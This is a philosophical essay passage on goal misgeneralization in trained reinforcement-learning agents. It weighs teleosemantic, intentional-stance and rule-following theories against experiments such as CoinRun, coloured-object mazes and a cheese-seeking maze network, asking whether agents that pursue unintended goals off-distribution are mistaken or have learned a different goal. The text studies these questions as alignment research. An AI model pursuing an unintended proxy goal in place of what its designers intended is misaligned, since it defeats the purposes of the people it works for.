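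Some defenders try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Neander argues that anything in nature organized so intricately has come from selection, so we habitually infer functions from the appearance of design, and that this habit misleads us in a case as unrealistic as Swampman. She and Millikan also compare content with water. People in 1700 might have thought water could exist without H₂O, but they would have been wrong, because water is H₂O. Likewise, if having content consists in having the right history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, even if we can easily imagine one.

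Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts is no counterexample. Critics doubt that a theory can explain what content is while allowing for content of some other kind. The reply also doesn't help with the identical training runs, because anyone could carry them out on an ordinary computer.

Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent. In a more realistic case, a network learns from labelled examples to copy a reinforcement learner's moves. Butlin denies that this network is an agent, even though it may behave the same way as the learner, because its own training wasn't sensitive to the consequences of its moves.

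*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* instead accepts the intuition at least in part, allowing Swampman some contents about the things around him. Others still link content to function but don't make function depend on history. The philosopher Bence Nanay holds that a part has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. This gives Swampman's parts functions from the start, since his eyes would help him survive. If we replace fitness with reward, however, the two identical agents would still differ as long as their different reward rules applied, because touching the coin would benefit one and reaching the cell would benefit the other.

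### The bacterium's magnet

Philosophers who agree on a history can still disagree about how to describe the function it produced. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and he raised this problem for his own theory. His example was a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, line it up with the earth's magnetic field. Swimming along the sloping field lines takes such bacteria down towards the mud (Frankel, *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, 1981). In Dretske's example, they find the oxygen-free conditions they need there.

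If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up into water that kills it. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, this looks like an error. But if their function is to indicate magnetic north, they have correctly indicated the direction of the local field, and the bacterium is only unlucky. Selection favoured the magnetosomes because they indicated oxygen-free water by indicating north, so both descriptions seem to fit. The same choice arises for the coin agent, where the right-hand end corresponds to magnetic north and the coin to oxygen-free water.

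Dretske concluded that the bacterium isn't a clear case of misrepresentation. He suggested that a creature's states have definite contents only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Such a creature's state couldn't be about a fixed set of signs, because the creature could always learn more. The coin agent might have learned other ways to find coins if its levels had required them, but the same signs sufficed in all its training levels.

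The example simplifies the biology. *Magnetic Misfits* (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, 2006) reports that Salt Pond, on Cape Cod, has dense populations of bacteria that swim towards geomagnetic south when exposed to high levels of oxygen. The accepted model was that all magnetic bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere swim north, and therefore down, under those conditions. The researchers observed the bacteria in the laboratory and cautioned that they might behave differently in the pond.

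The bacteria also respond to oxygen. They move up or down along the magnetic field until they reach a layer where the oxygen level is neither too high nor too low. The magnet may therefore provide a line to search along, while something else in the bacterium responds to the oxygen. This doesn't remove Dretske's problem, which arises for any simple detector that finds one thing by responding to another. But it shows how much a claim about function depends on history. Biologists have to reconstruct that history, whereas researchers can record every level and reward in the coin agent's training.

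### Climbing towards red

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992) makes the gap between what a creature responds to and what benefits it much wider. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads solely because the climbers escape them. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

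On Millikan's theory, the content of a state is the condition that must hold for the systems that use it to do their job in the normal way, meaning the way that explains why those systems exist. The system that takes the kimu uphill exists because it kept earlier kimu away from snorf, which it could do only if the brain state occurred when there were fewer snorf uphill. So the state means roughly "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

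Pietroski finds this implausible because the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if we planted a red flag in the middle of it. Millikan replies that the property a state represents needn't be the property that causes it. For example, a tortoise can think that there is food ahead, although it can't see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's description by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see red seems reason enough to climb a hill, and cognitive scientists may want to explain how an animal's mind works, whether or not the explanation makes its behaviour reasonable.

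Neander's theory implies, as Pietroski wants, that the kimu's sensory state is about red. She holds that a sensory state is about whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. A kimu's visual system responds to red and has never responded to the absence of snorfs, and selection can't have favoured it for a sensitivity it never had. For the same reason, she holds that the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan holds that it is about frog food.

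Neander's theory still allows for errors. Frogs with some kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and their signals are then false. But a healthy frog that snaps at a small dark pellet has made no mistake about what it sees, even though the pellet is not food.

Neander also avoids the conclusion that G is merely about a pattern of pixels. A system may respond to an object by responding to the light the object reflects. Neander holds that the system's state is then about the object if selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. This rules out the pixels that depict a coin, because responding to them is a means of responding to the coin, but it doesn't rule out the right-hand end, which isn't a stage in the process by which a coin causes a response.

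Millikan's theory takes the content from the last column of the table, while Neander's principle takes it from the middle column. However, Neander developed her principle for sensory states in animals, not for bacteria or networks.

| Case | What the detecting part responds to | What the part that uses the signal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | The local magnetic field | Water with suitable oxygen |
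| Frog | Something small, dark and moving | Food |
| Kimu | Red | A place without snorf |
| Coin agent, if its network ignores coins | The look of the right-hand end | The coin |

### The coin agent's signal

To apply Millikan's theory to the coin agent, we can treat the network layers that process the screen as the producer of G, and the layers that turn G into moves as its user. If the user's function is to get the agent to the coin, it can do this in the normal way only when a coin is at the place that activated G. So G means roughly "coin there". When the end of a level activates G and no coin is there, G is false, as the misrepresentation reading requires.

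Critics worry that Millikan's approach makes contents too specific. An infected fly doesn't nourish a frog, so the frog's signal might have to mean "uninfected frog food". Millikan answers that the frog's eyes receive no information about infection, so its visual system can't have the function of signalling it. This answer doesn't remove the coin from G's content, because in training the sight of the right-hand end did carry information that a coin was there, even if the network never responded to the coin's own appearance.

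On Neander's principle, what G represents depends on what the screen-processing layers respond to. If they respond only to the appearance of the right-hand end, G is about that end. It is then accurate in the altered levels, as the accurate-pursuit reading requires, and would be false only if something else activated it, such as a wall in the middle of a level. If the layers respond to the coin's appearance, G may be about the coin.

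The coin agent differs most from the kimu in that researchers have to find out whether it detects coins, whereas Pietroski stipulates that the kimu don't detect snorf. Shah and colleagues' test with invisible coins showed that their agents didn't need to see a coin to run to the end. On Neander's principle, this favours the right-hand end as the content. But the coin's appearance may still have played a part in training, and a state may respond to both the coin and the end.

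Neander's and Millikan's theories also assign different contents to the agents' signals in the case of the identical training runs. The two networks respond to the same things, and if they respond only to the look of the right-hand end, training kept that response in both. On Neander's principle, both agents then have accurate signals about the end, whichever rule rewarded them. On Millikan's theory, one agent's signal is about the coin and the other's is about the cell, because the systems that use these signals acquired different functions.

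Neander's theory covers only sensory states, so it doesn't determine what the agent's goal is about. Someone could accept it for G and Papineau's theory for the goal. The agent would then see the right-hand end correctly and have the goal of reaching the coin, but go to the end because doing so had always brought it to the coin. The misrepresentation reading would still be right only if something in the agent represented the coin as being at the end. If the network contains only a learned connection between seeing the end and running towards it, that connection may fail to serve the goal without being false, just as a damaged pineal gland fails without misrepresenting anything.

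## Accounts of content from present behaviour and correction

Teleosemantics needs a record of an agent's history. But someone who found the coin agent on an unlabelled disk could still watch it play and soon predict where it would run. According to another family of views, that person would already know the agent's goal, because an agent's goal is whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour.

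### The intentional stance

The best-known view of this kind comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect a smoke alarm to go off if there is smoke. Or we can take the intentional stance, which Dennett describes as interpreting a thing's behaviour "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). We work out what the thing ought to believe, given its surroundings and what it can detect, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

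The strategy is useless for a stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do. But Orseau and colleagues point out that the strategy can work well even for a system that only reacts. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo turns board positions into moves. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The coin agent's network likewise turns screens into moves, and on Dennett's view this is no reason to deny that it has a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes his position as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well that description models it.

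This approach tends to favour the accurate-pursuit reading once an agent acts coherently off-distribution. In the training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants the right-hand end" predicted the same runs. In the altered levels, the coin is in plain view and the agent deals competently with everything else on the screen, so an interpreter who treats it as rational will assume that it knows where the coin is. An agent that knew this and wanted the coin would go to it. To keep the coin as the goal, the interpreter would have to attribute a false belief that persists even though the agent sees the coin in level after level. That would portray the agent as less rational without improving the predictions.

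The intentional stance allows false beliefs to be attributed to an agent when they help explain its behaviour. If the agent ran to the end, found no coin, and turned back to search the ledges, the best interpretation would be that it wanted the coin and had been wrong about the coin's location. The more smoothly an agent pursues the unintended goal, the less a false belief helps to explain what it does.

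In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan doubts that fitting a pattern explains anything. If every boy in a room was born on a weekday, we can infer that Johnny, who is in the room, was too, but we haven't explained why. She also asks why a partial fit should lead us to expect more of the same. If the visible corner of a sheet of paper had marks that looked like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, Millikan argues, we can expect a creature to go on acting rationally only because we assume that natural selection shaped it to do so. The designers of the coin agent had likewise seen only part of its behaviour, and that part fitted two different patterns.

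### The agents-and-devices test

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation, and Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on it. The calculation compares two explanations of a path τ that a system has taken. On one explanation the system is an agent, which moves so as to achieve some goal. On the other it is a device, which follows some fixed rule from what it senses to what it does. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the test takes a weighted average, or mixture, over them:

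p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here R ranges over the reward functions that could be the agent's goal, and d ranges over the possible devices. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would take this path, and η_agt(R) is the prior, the weight that the observer gives to R before seeing the path. The corresponding terms for devices work the same way. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

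p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there.

The test used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal square that was either fixed or random. Four types of path were generated by rule, without training a network. The misgeneralizing path takes the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. The path that imitates a loss of skill moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the one route the policy has memorized, which it then follows to the end. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a more probable path.

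| Type of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders, having memorized only one route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test therefore separates goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill, as Langosco and colleagues wanted, but they had designed the paths to be clear examples of each. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

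### Where the priors matter

An example from Orseau and colleagues shows how much the prior can matter. In their gridworld, a triangle moves among four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. On one path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns round before reaching it, and goes to the green one. If the prior assumes that an agent never changes goals, the negative logarithm is about 92 for the agent mixture and 64 for the device mixture, so the triangle looks like a device. If the prior allows agents to change goals occasionally, the figure for the agent mixture falls to about 30 for the same path, and the triangle is almost certainly an agent.

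Langosco and colleagues gave equal weight to every goal of the form "be at this square", including the square the goal had moved to. They also assumed that an agent knows where it is and how its moves work. None of their hypotheses described an agent that wants the moved goal but falsely believes it is still in its old place. The misgeneralizing path could therefore count as evidence of an unintended goal, but not of a false belief about the intended one.

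Even with the missing hypothesis added, an observer couldn't tell from the agent's path which hypothesis is true. Suppose an observer of CoinRun assigns a prior of 0.3 to "it wants the right-hand end and knows where the coin is", and 0.1 to "it wants the coin and is certain that it is at the right-hand end". Both hypotheses give the same probability to a run past the coin, say 0.8. Multiplying each prior by 0.8 gives 0.24 and 0.08, so the first hypothesis is still three times as likely as the second. A thousand more such runs wouldn't change that ratio, because it comes entirely from the priors.

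Later mathematical work on the intentional stance accepts this consequence. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) attributes goals and beliefs together, treating a system as if it were trying to make some event as probable as possible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can be told apart from non-agents even in principle. If this is right, the 0.9999 measures how well one set of goals describes the path compared with one set of devices, and it can't show that the agent's goal is really about the old square.

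### The two-bitser

Dennett argues that when interpretations tie like this, there may be nothing left to discover. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines a "two-bitser", a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state Dennett calls Q, and it releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight may also put the machine into Q, and we would naturally say it has mistaken the slug for a quarter.

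Someone then ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboa, a Panamanian coin, is so similar to a US quarter in size, weight and metal that it puts the machine into Q every time. If the move is a prank, the machine's job is still to detect US quarters, and every quarter-balboa it accepts is a mistake. But if a Panamanian company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, its job is now to detect those, even though nothing inside it is different. Q is then correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and mistaken when a US quarter does.

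Dennett concludes that what Q means depends on how the machine fits into people's purposes. If those purposes don't settle what its job is, no deeper fact determines whether it is making a mistake. He thinks the same is true of us. In a passage quoted in Nanay's *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), Dennett compares a shopping list in the head with one on paper. He says that what the items on either list mean depends on "the role they play in the larger scheme of purposes", and that in our case those purposes derive from natural selection.

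Moving the coin agent to the altered levels is like moving the vending machine to Panama in Dennett's example. Suppose a games studio acquires the trained agent to test whether players can cross its new levels, where coins are scattered as decoration. When the agent runs past a coin to the right-hand end, it does what the studio wants but not what its designers wanted. Dennett could still say that "it wants the right-hand end" is the more useful description because it predicts the agent's behaviour better. But he would deny that any further fact about the agent makes its run an error or a success independently of the designers' or the studio's purposes.

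Someone who believes in definite contents could reply that a drinks machine is a poor model for a mind, because its states have only the meanings people give them, so a change of owner can change those meanings. Dennett answers that human meanings are also derived, from natural selection. Nanay objects that this relies on the disputed biological claim that selection can explain why organisms have the traits they have. Sober argues that it can't. If an animal inherited a useful trait that its mother gained by mutation, the death of an uncle who lacked the trait does not help explain why the animal has it. This objection has less force for the coin agent, because training repeatedly changed the same network that now plays the game.

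Millikan accepts that our thoughts get their contents from natural selection and learning, but she thinks these processes make most of those contents fairly definite. When a trait's function changes, it may have no single function for a while, which she dismisses as "temporary and uninteresting indeterminacy". She is more interested in cases where selection pulls a trait in two directions. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A state can also lose its definite content in abnormal conditions. Someone who looks through a stereoscope sees one picture, and nothing determines whether it is the one in front of the left eye or the right. But these are local problems, and a defender of definite contents can accept them as long as it is definite which states are affected.

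On Millikan's view, the studio wouldn't change what the agent's states are about just by running it, because that doesn't change its training history. If the studio trained the agent further on the studio's own levels, there might be a period when it was indefinite what the states were about. So Dennett's story doesn't refute the view that history determines content. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the standard of error in the agent's present behaviour, which is the same whoever owns the agent.

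### What an agent will do and what would be correct

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general objection to finding such a standard in behaviour. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

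x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. The training levels in CoinRun are like those small sums, because everything the agent did in them fits both pursuing the coin and pursuing the right-hand end of the level.

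The obvious answer is that she was disposed to say 125. Kripke replies that dispositions can't account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that this person means addition and gets it wrong. But if they mean whatever function their answers fit, they mean some other function, and 28 is the right answer.

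Kripke's more basic objection is that a disposition is a fact about what someone will do, whereas meaning addition by "plus" determines what she should answer, even if she is tired and answers something else. He writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

His objection applies directly to the word "misgeneralize". A complete description of the coin agent's dispositions would show how it generalizes, but not that it should have generalized differently. The standard for calling its generalization wrong has to come from another source. In the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues, that source is the requirement that the agent get low reward under the designers' reward function. The comparison of agents and devices adds only that the agent has some goal.

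The main dispositionalist reply is that only some dispositions count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a recent version by Jared Warren, on which someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to correct sums tends towards zero as she answers more questions. She can therefore mean addition and still make mistakes when drunk, and occasionally when sober.

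Critics answer that she might be clear-headed and mean a different function, which she consistently gets wrong. Ruling this out seems to require defining "normal" in a way that assumes she means addition. The coin agent raises a similar problem. Turning its view upside down corrupts the network's input, so that situation is plausibly abnormal, but placing the coin on a ledge doesn't interfere with anything. If the altered levels are normal, the agent's stable disposition is to run to the right-hand end, and the accurate-pursuit reading is correct. If only the training levels are normal, the disposition fits the coin and the end equally well. We could make the coin the only answer by calling a level abnormal whenever the agent misses the coin, but that would assume what we wanted to show.

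Other philosophers hold that a word has conditions in which it applies correctly, but that nothing follows from this about what anyone ought to do. This seems reasonable for goals, since a goal can have a satisfaction condition without anyone being obliged to bring it about. But it does not explain what gives the coin agent's goal one satisfaction condition rather than another.

David Lewis suggested that what we mean depends partly on which properties are more natural than others. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different, so addition is the more eligible meaning. This might exclude an artificial goal such as "the coin until training stops, and the right-hand end afterwards". It doesn't obviously help us choose between the coin and the right-hand end, since neither involves such a switch.

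### Content as the direction of correction

Agents also have dispositions to change in response to their own mistakes. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) tries to derive the standard of error from these dispositions. The theory covers systems that predict their next sensory input, compare the prediction with the actual input, and adjust their representations to reduce the difference. Roughly, a representation in such a system is about whatever in the environment it would most likely come to track better through this process, if it changed at all.

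Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. Earlier learning leads it to expect quacking and feathers, and when neither appears, it has evidence that something is wrong. It may then give more weight to quacking and less to shape. The animal doesn't need to know what its representation is ultimately about, because it only checks its present expectations against what it senses. A bad adjustment leads to more failed predictions, so it tends not to last. If the adjustments would settle on ducks, the representation was already about ducks when the decoy triggered it, so the animal made a mistake.

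Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so no earlier period of perfect performance could make her thought about cats. But she was very likely to learn the difference, so Buckner concludes that she was already thinking of cats and was wrong about the tiger. He contrasts her with frogs that keep snapping at pellets however often the pellets turn out not to be flies. If the frogs can't revise their response, he holds, they lack this more ambitious kind of representation, though they may have simpler contents from natural selection or basic conditioning.

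The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food and behave differently when another raven is watching. Sceptics argued that they might be responding only to a rival's line of gaze, not to whether the rival could see them. Buckner and two colleagues let ravens learn to steal food by looking through a peephole. The ravens then hid food near an open peephole, with no rival in view, while recorded raven sounds played in the next room. They guarded their food as if a rival were watching. Buckner takes this as evidence that they represented seeing all along, because they could use a new cue when no gaze was visible. Not all his critics are convinced, but a similar experiment could test whether the coin agent can learn to use a new sign of a coin, such as a sound, and then follow it away from the right-hand end.

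### A frozen agent and one that keeps learning

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, when the agent's parameters were frozen and the results of its runs could no longer change them. The agent also had no memory from one screen to the next, because the researchers left out the parts of the network that would have provided it. When it reached an end with no coin, it couldn't compare this with any earlier expectation, and it still ran to the end in the next level. On Buckner's theory, the agent is like the frog. It may have a simple state that responds to the look of the right-hand end, and that state is accurate when the end is there. Nothing in the frozen agent could make running past the coin an error by its own standard.

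What the agent would have learned if training had resumed does not determine its goal, because that depends on who resumed the training and which reward they chose. The researchers could have trained it to go to the coin, but the games studio could train the same network to prefer the right-hand end even more strongly. If a frozen agent's goal were whatever further training would lead it towards, it would have as many goals as there are people who might retrain it.

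*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition raises the same question about what counts as part of the system. If the reward came from reaching the left-hand wall instead of the coin, the network together with its training program would adapt, but the frozen network would behave as before.

If the agent kept learning in the altered levels, still earning 10 for touching the coin, it would probably come to prefer the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents were much better at pursuing it wherever it lay. This shows that a small amount of contrary evidence during training can affect what agents learn to pursue. It doesn't show how quickly an agent with a settled habit would change, because those agents had the varied levels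 from the start.

Even so, this agent wouldn't clearly be correcting itself. The reward comes from a rule the designers wrote, and Buckner excludes cases where an outside source tells the system whether it was right, because that source would already be judging correctness, which a theory of content is supposed to explain. He also thinks basic reward learning produces only the simpler kind of content. Running past the coin would be an error by the training program's standard, but we would still need a reason to call that standard the agent's own.

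A better candidate would be an agent that also learns to predict its next screen. After the original training, it would expect to see a coin whenever it reached the right-hand end. In altered levels, the coin would not appear there, and the agent could detect its absence without any reward. It would gradually learn to represent the coin and the end separately. We could then apply the evidence-correction test. If the agent used this knowledge to go to the coin, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so in the altered levels, its earlier runs past the coin were probably errors by its own standard. We would need such a test because Buckner's theory covers only what the agent's representations are about, not which of them is its goal.

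The answer would still depend on where the agent was learning. Buckner quotes William James, who doubted that we would distinguish cold from wet if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. An agent that stayed in the original levels would have no reason to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, since each would perfectly predict the other. Its corrections would lead towards the coin alone only in levels where the coin was somewhere else. Unlike the teleosemantic theories, this one gives the same answer for the two agents from the identical training runs, provided that they face the same levels and correct themselves in the same way. But it also implies that moving a learning agent to new levels can change what its present state is about before the agent has learned anything there, much as shipping the two-bitser to Panama could change what counted as its mistake.

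## Whether there is one definite unintended goal

On the accurate-pursuit reading, the coin agent has a definite goal, so we should be able to say what it is. "The right-hand end of the level", the description used so far, is a label for what the agent appeared to do when the coin moved. "Go to the tall wall" and "keep moving right" describe the same runs, because every training level ended at a wall on the right. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to separate these descriptions, and the tests gave different results for two parts of the agent.

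### The actor and the critic

Their method trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses the moves. The critic receives the same screen as the actor and estimates its value, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on. During training, the actor shifts towards moves that lead to higher estimates. After training, the actor can play without the critic.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as strongly as the coin.

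They then made the end wall permeable. An actor pursuing what the critic rated highly would stop at the wall or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran straight through and kept going right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

If the agent has one goal, we have to decide whether the actor or the critic determines it. The actor is the better candidate, because removing the critic after training wouldn't change the agent's moves. If the actor determines the goal, "go to the wall" is the wrong description, but two others remain. The agent can satisfy "get as far right as possible" by reaching a particular place. No state of the level would satisfy "keep moving right", which may describe a habit rather than a goal. Levels that double back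 to the left would help distinguish the two. The agents-and-devices test couldn't have detected a goal of moving right, because every goal it considered had the form "be at this square".

One could argue instead that the critic determines the goal, since it evaluates outcomes and its estimates shaped the actor. Its estimate is a forecast of reward, like the output of PlaNet's reward model, and the forecast is false at a wall with no coin. But while PlaNet uses its forecasts to choose what to do, the trained coin agent runs competently to the right without using the critic's forecast. So misrepresentation describes the critic fairly well, and accurate pursuit may describe the actor, but neither describes the whole agent.

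The permeable wall is also a new situation for both parts. In training the wall was solid and touching the coin ended the attempt, so the agent had never been beyond a wall. Its behaviour there shows how the trained network generalises, but not that training favoured "beyond the wall" over "up to the wall".

### The yellow line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent had to rely on the line's appearance rather than its position. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. This suggests that its goal had been "a yellow thing" all along, rather than the line.

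Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this conclusion by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They first found a flaw in the original comparison. The program shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89 percent may therefore come from agents that couldn't see the red line. With the objects redrawn to stay visible, most agents still preferred the yellow gem.

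The agents don't receive yellow as a single colour. Each picture reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | 255 | 255 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 |

An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line at all, so it goes to the yellow gem. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, and may prefer the line because its shape is familiar. Many agents preferred the green line, although others that differed only in the random seed used for training preferred the gem.

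When choosing between a red and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape as well as a weaker preference for green.

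An agent that used the green channel was looking for something like "an object that is bright in green", which includes green things as well as yellow ones. So "a yellow thing" was probably not the goal of most of these agents. The experimenters said "yellow" because that was the closest word for the difference between the yellow gem and the red line.

Each finished network had its dispositions before anyone tested them, so its preference existed before the gem appeared. But the training task didn't determine which preference an agent would have, since a different random seed could produce another one. A claim about the unintended goal of "the agent trained on yellow lines" may therefore be true of one network and false of another. Even for a single network, choosing the gem doesn't rule out misrepresentation, because the agent might be looking for the line and mistake anything bright in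 the green channel for it.

### Scores for shape and colour

Brown and Young studied such preferences more systematically in the experiment with small mazes and coloured shapes. They analysed the preferences of 108 agents. Twelve had learned to reach a single object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 had learned to reach one object and then trained on a second. The researchers then gave every agent 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. These objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

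They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Under this formula, if an agent picks a cross over a plus 76 percent of the time, and the plus over a ring 76 percent of the time, each gap is 200 points, so the cross scores 400 points above the ring. The agent should then pick the cross over the ring about 91 percent of the time. An agent with no stable preferences would often violate such predictions. The scores were 89.73 percent accurate on held-out pairs, measured across a larger set of 298 agents with near-ties excluded.

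The agents rank the objects even when no red cross is present, and much of the ranking comes from separate values for colour and shape. If an agent values "cross" at 3 and "red" at 1, it prefers a black cross to a red ring, and a red cross to both. The red cross is then just the object with the highest total among those the agent met in training. If the red cross were the agent's single target, a black cross and a red ring would both fail to satisfy the goal, and the agent would have no reason to rank them. It might pick either or wander about.

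Values from earlier training also persist. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent that had trained only on the cross. When both training objects were red, the second stage made the agent value red more, and it came to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. The agents are therefore closer to Soares's AI with a mixture of goals than to one with a single wrong goal, such as reaching the object it was last trained on.

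However, an object's value isn't simply the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Brown and Young measured how far various predictions were from the agents' actual choices. The distance was 0.37 for guessing, 0.12 for predictions using a value for each colour and shape, and 0.09 for predictions using a separate value for each object. We would expect part of the last improvement from fitting 24 numbers per agent instead of 10, but some of it may come from particular combinations of colour and shape.

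Resemblance to a single target could explain the scores, but not all of the agents' behavior. Perhaps the agent's only goal is the red cross, and the network treats a black cross as more similar to it than a red ring is. Brown and Young's model gives this some support, because they interpret part of it as measuring how similar the network treats two objects as being. But resemblance to a cross can't explain why an agent that finished its training on a cross still pursues blue things. Explaining that would require at least two targets, one from each stage of training.

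The accurate-pursuit reading can still hold if a goal can be a ranking rather than a single state of affairs. An agent would then pursue its goal accurately by choosing the highest-ranked object available. But this claim is weaker than the original, because no state simply fulfils a ranking, and we can no longer say that the agent's goal was one specific thing instead of the intended one.

The maze experiment has several limits. Brown and Young built every object from one colour and one shape, so a scheme of separate values for colour and shape was likely to fit. They used one type of network, one training method and one kind of task, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much the seed can matter, although Brown and Young argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for the single seed. The coin agent chose between an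 object and a place, and the maze experiment doesn't show how to put those on one scale.

Langosco and colleagues designed a maze that does offer that kind of choice. The agent is a mouse that trained with cheese in or near the top-right corner and was later tested with the cheese elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided, the same network sometimes took one and sometimes the other. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was correct 71.4 percent of the time. Predictions that used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes divided, were correct 82.4 percent of the time. The cheese attracted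 the mouse more when it was visually close, even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it.

Inside the network, the researchers found eleven channels, or grids of activity, that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single value in one channel could send the mouse to a location with no cheese. So this network represents the intended target and uses that representation, but it also goes to the corner.

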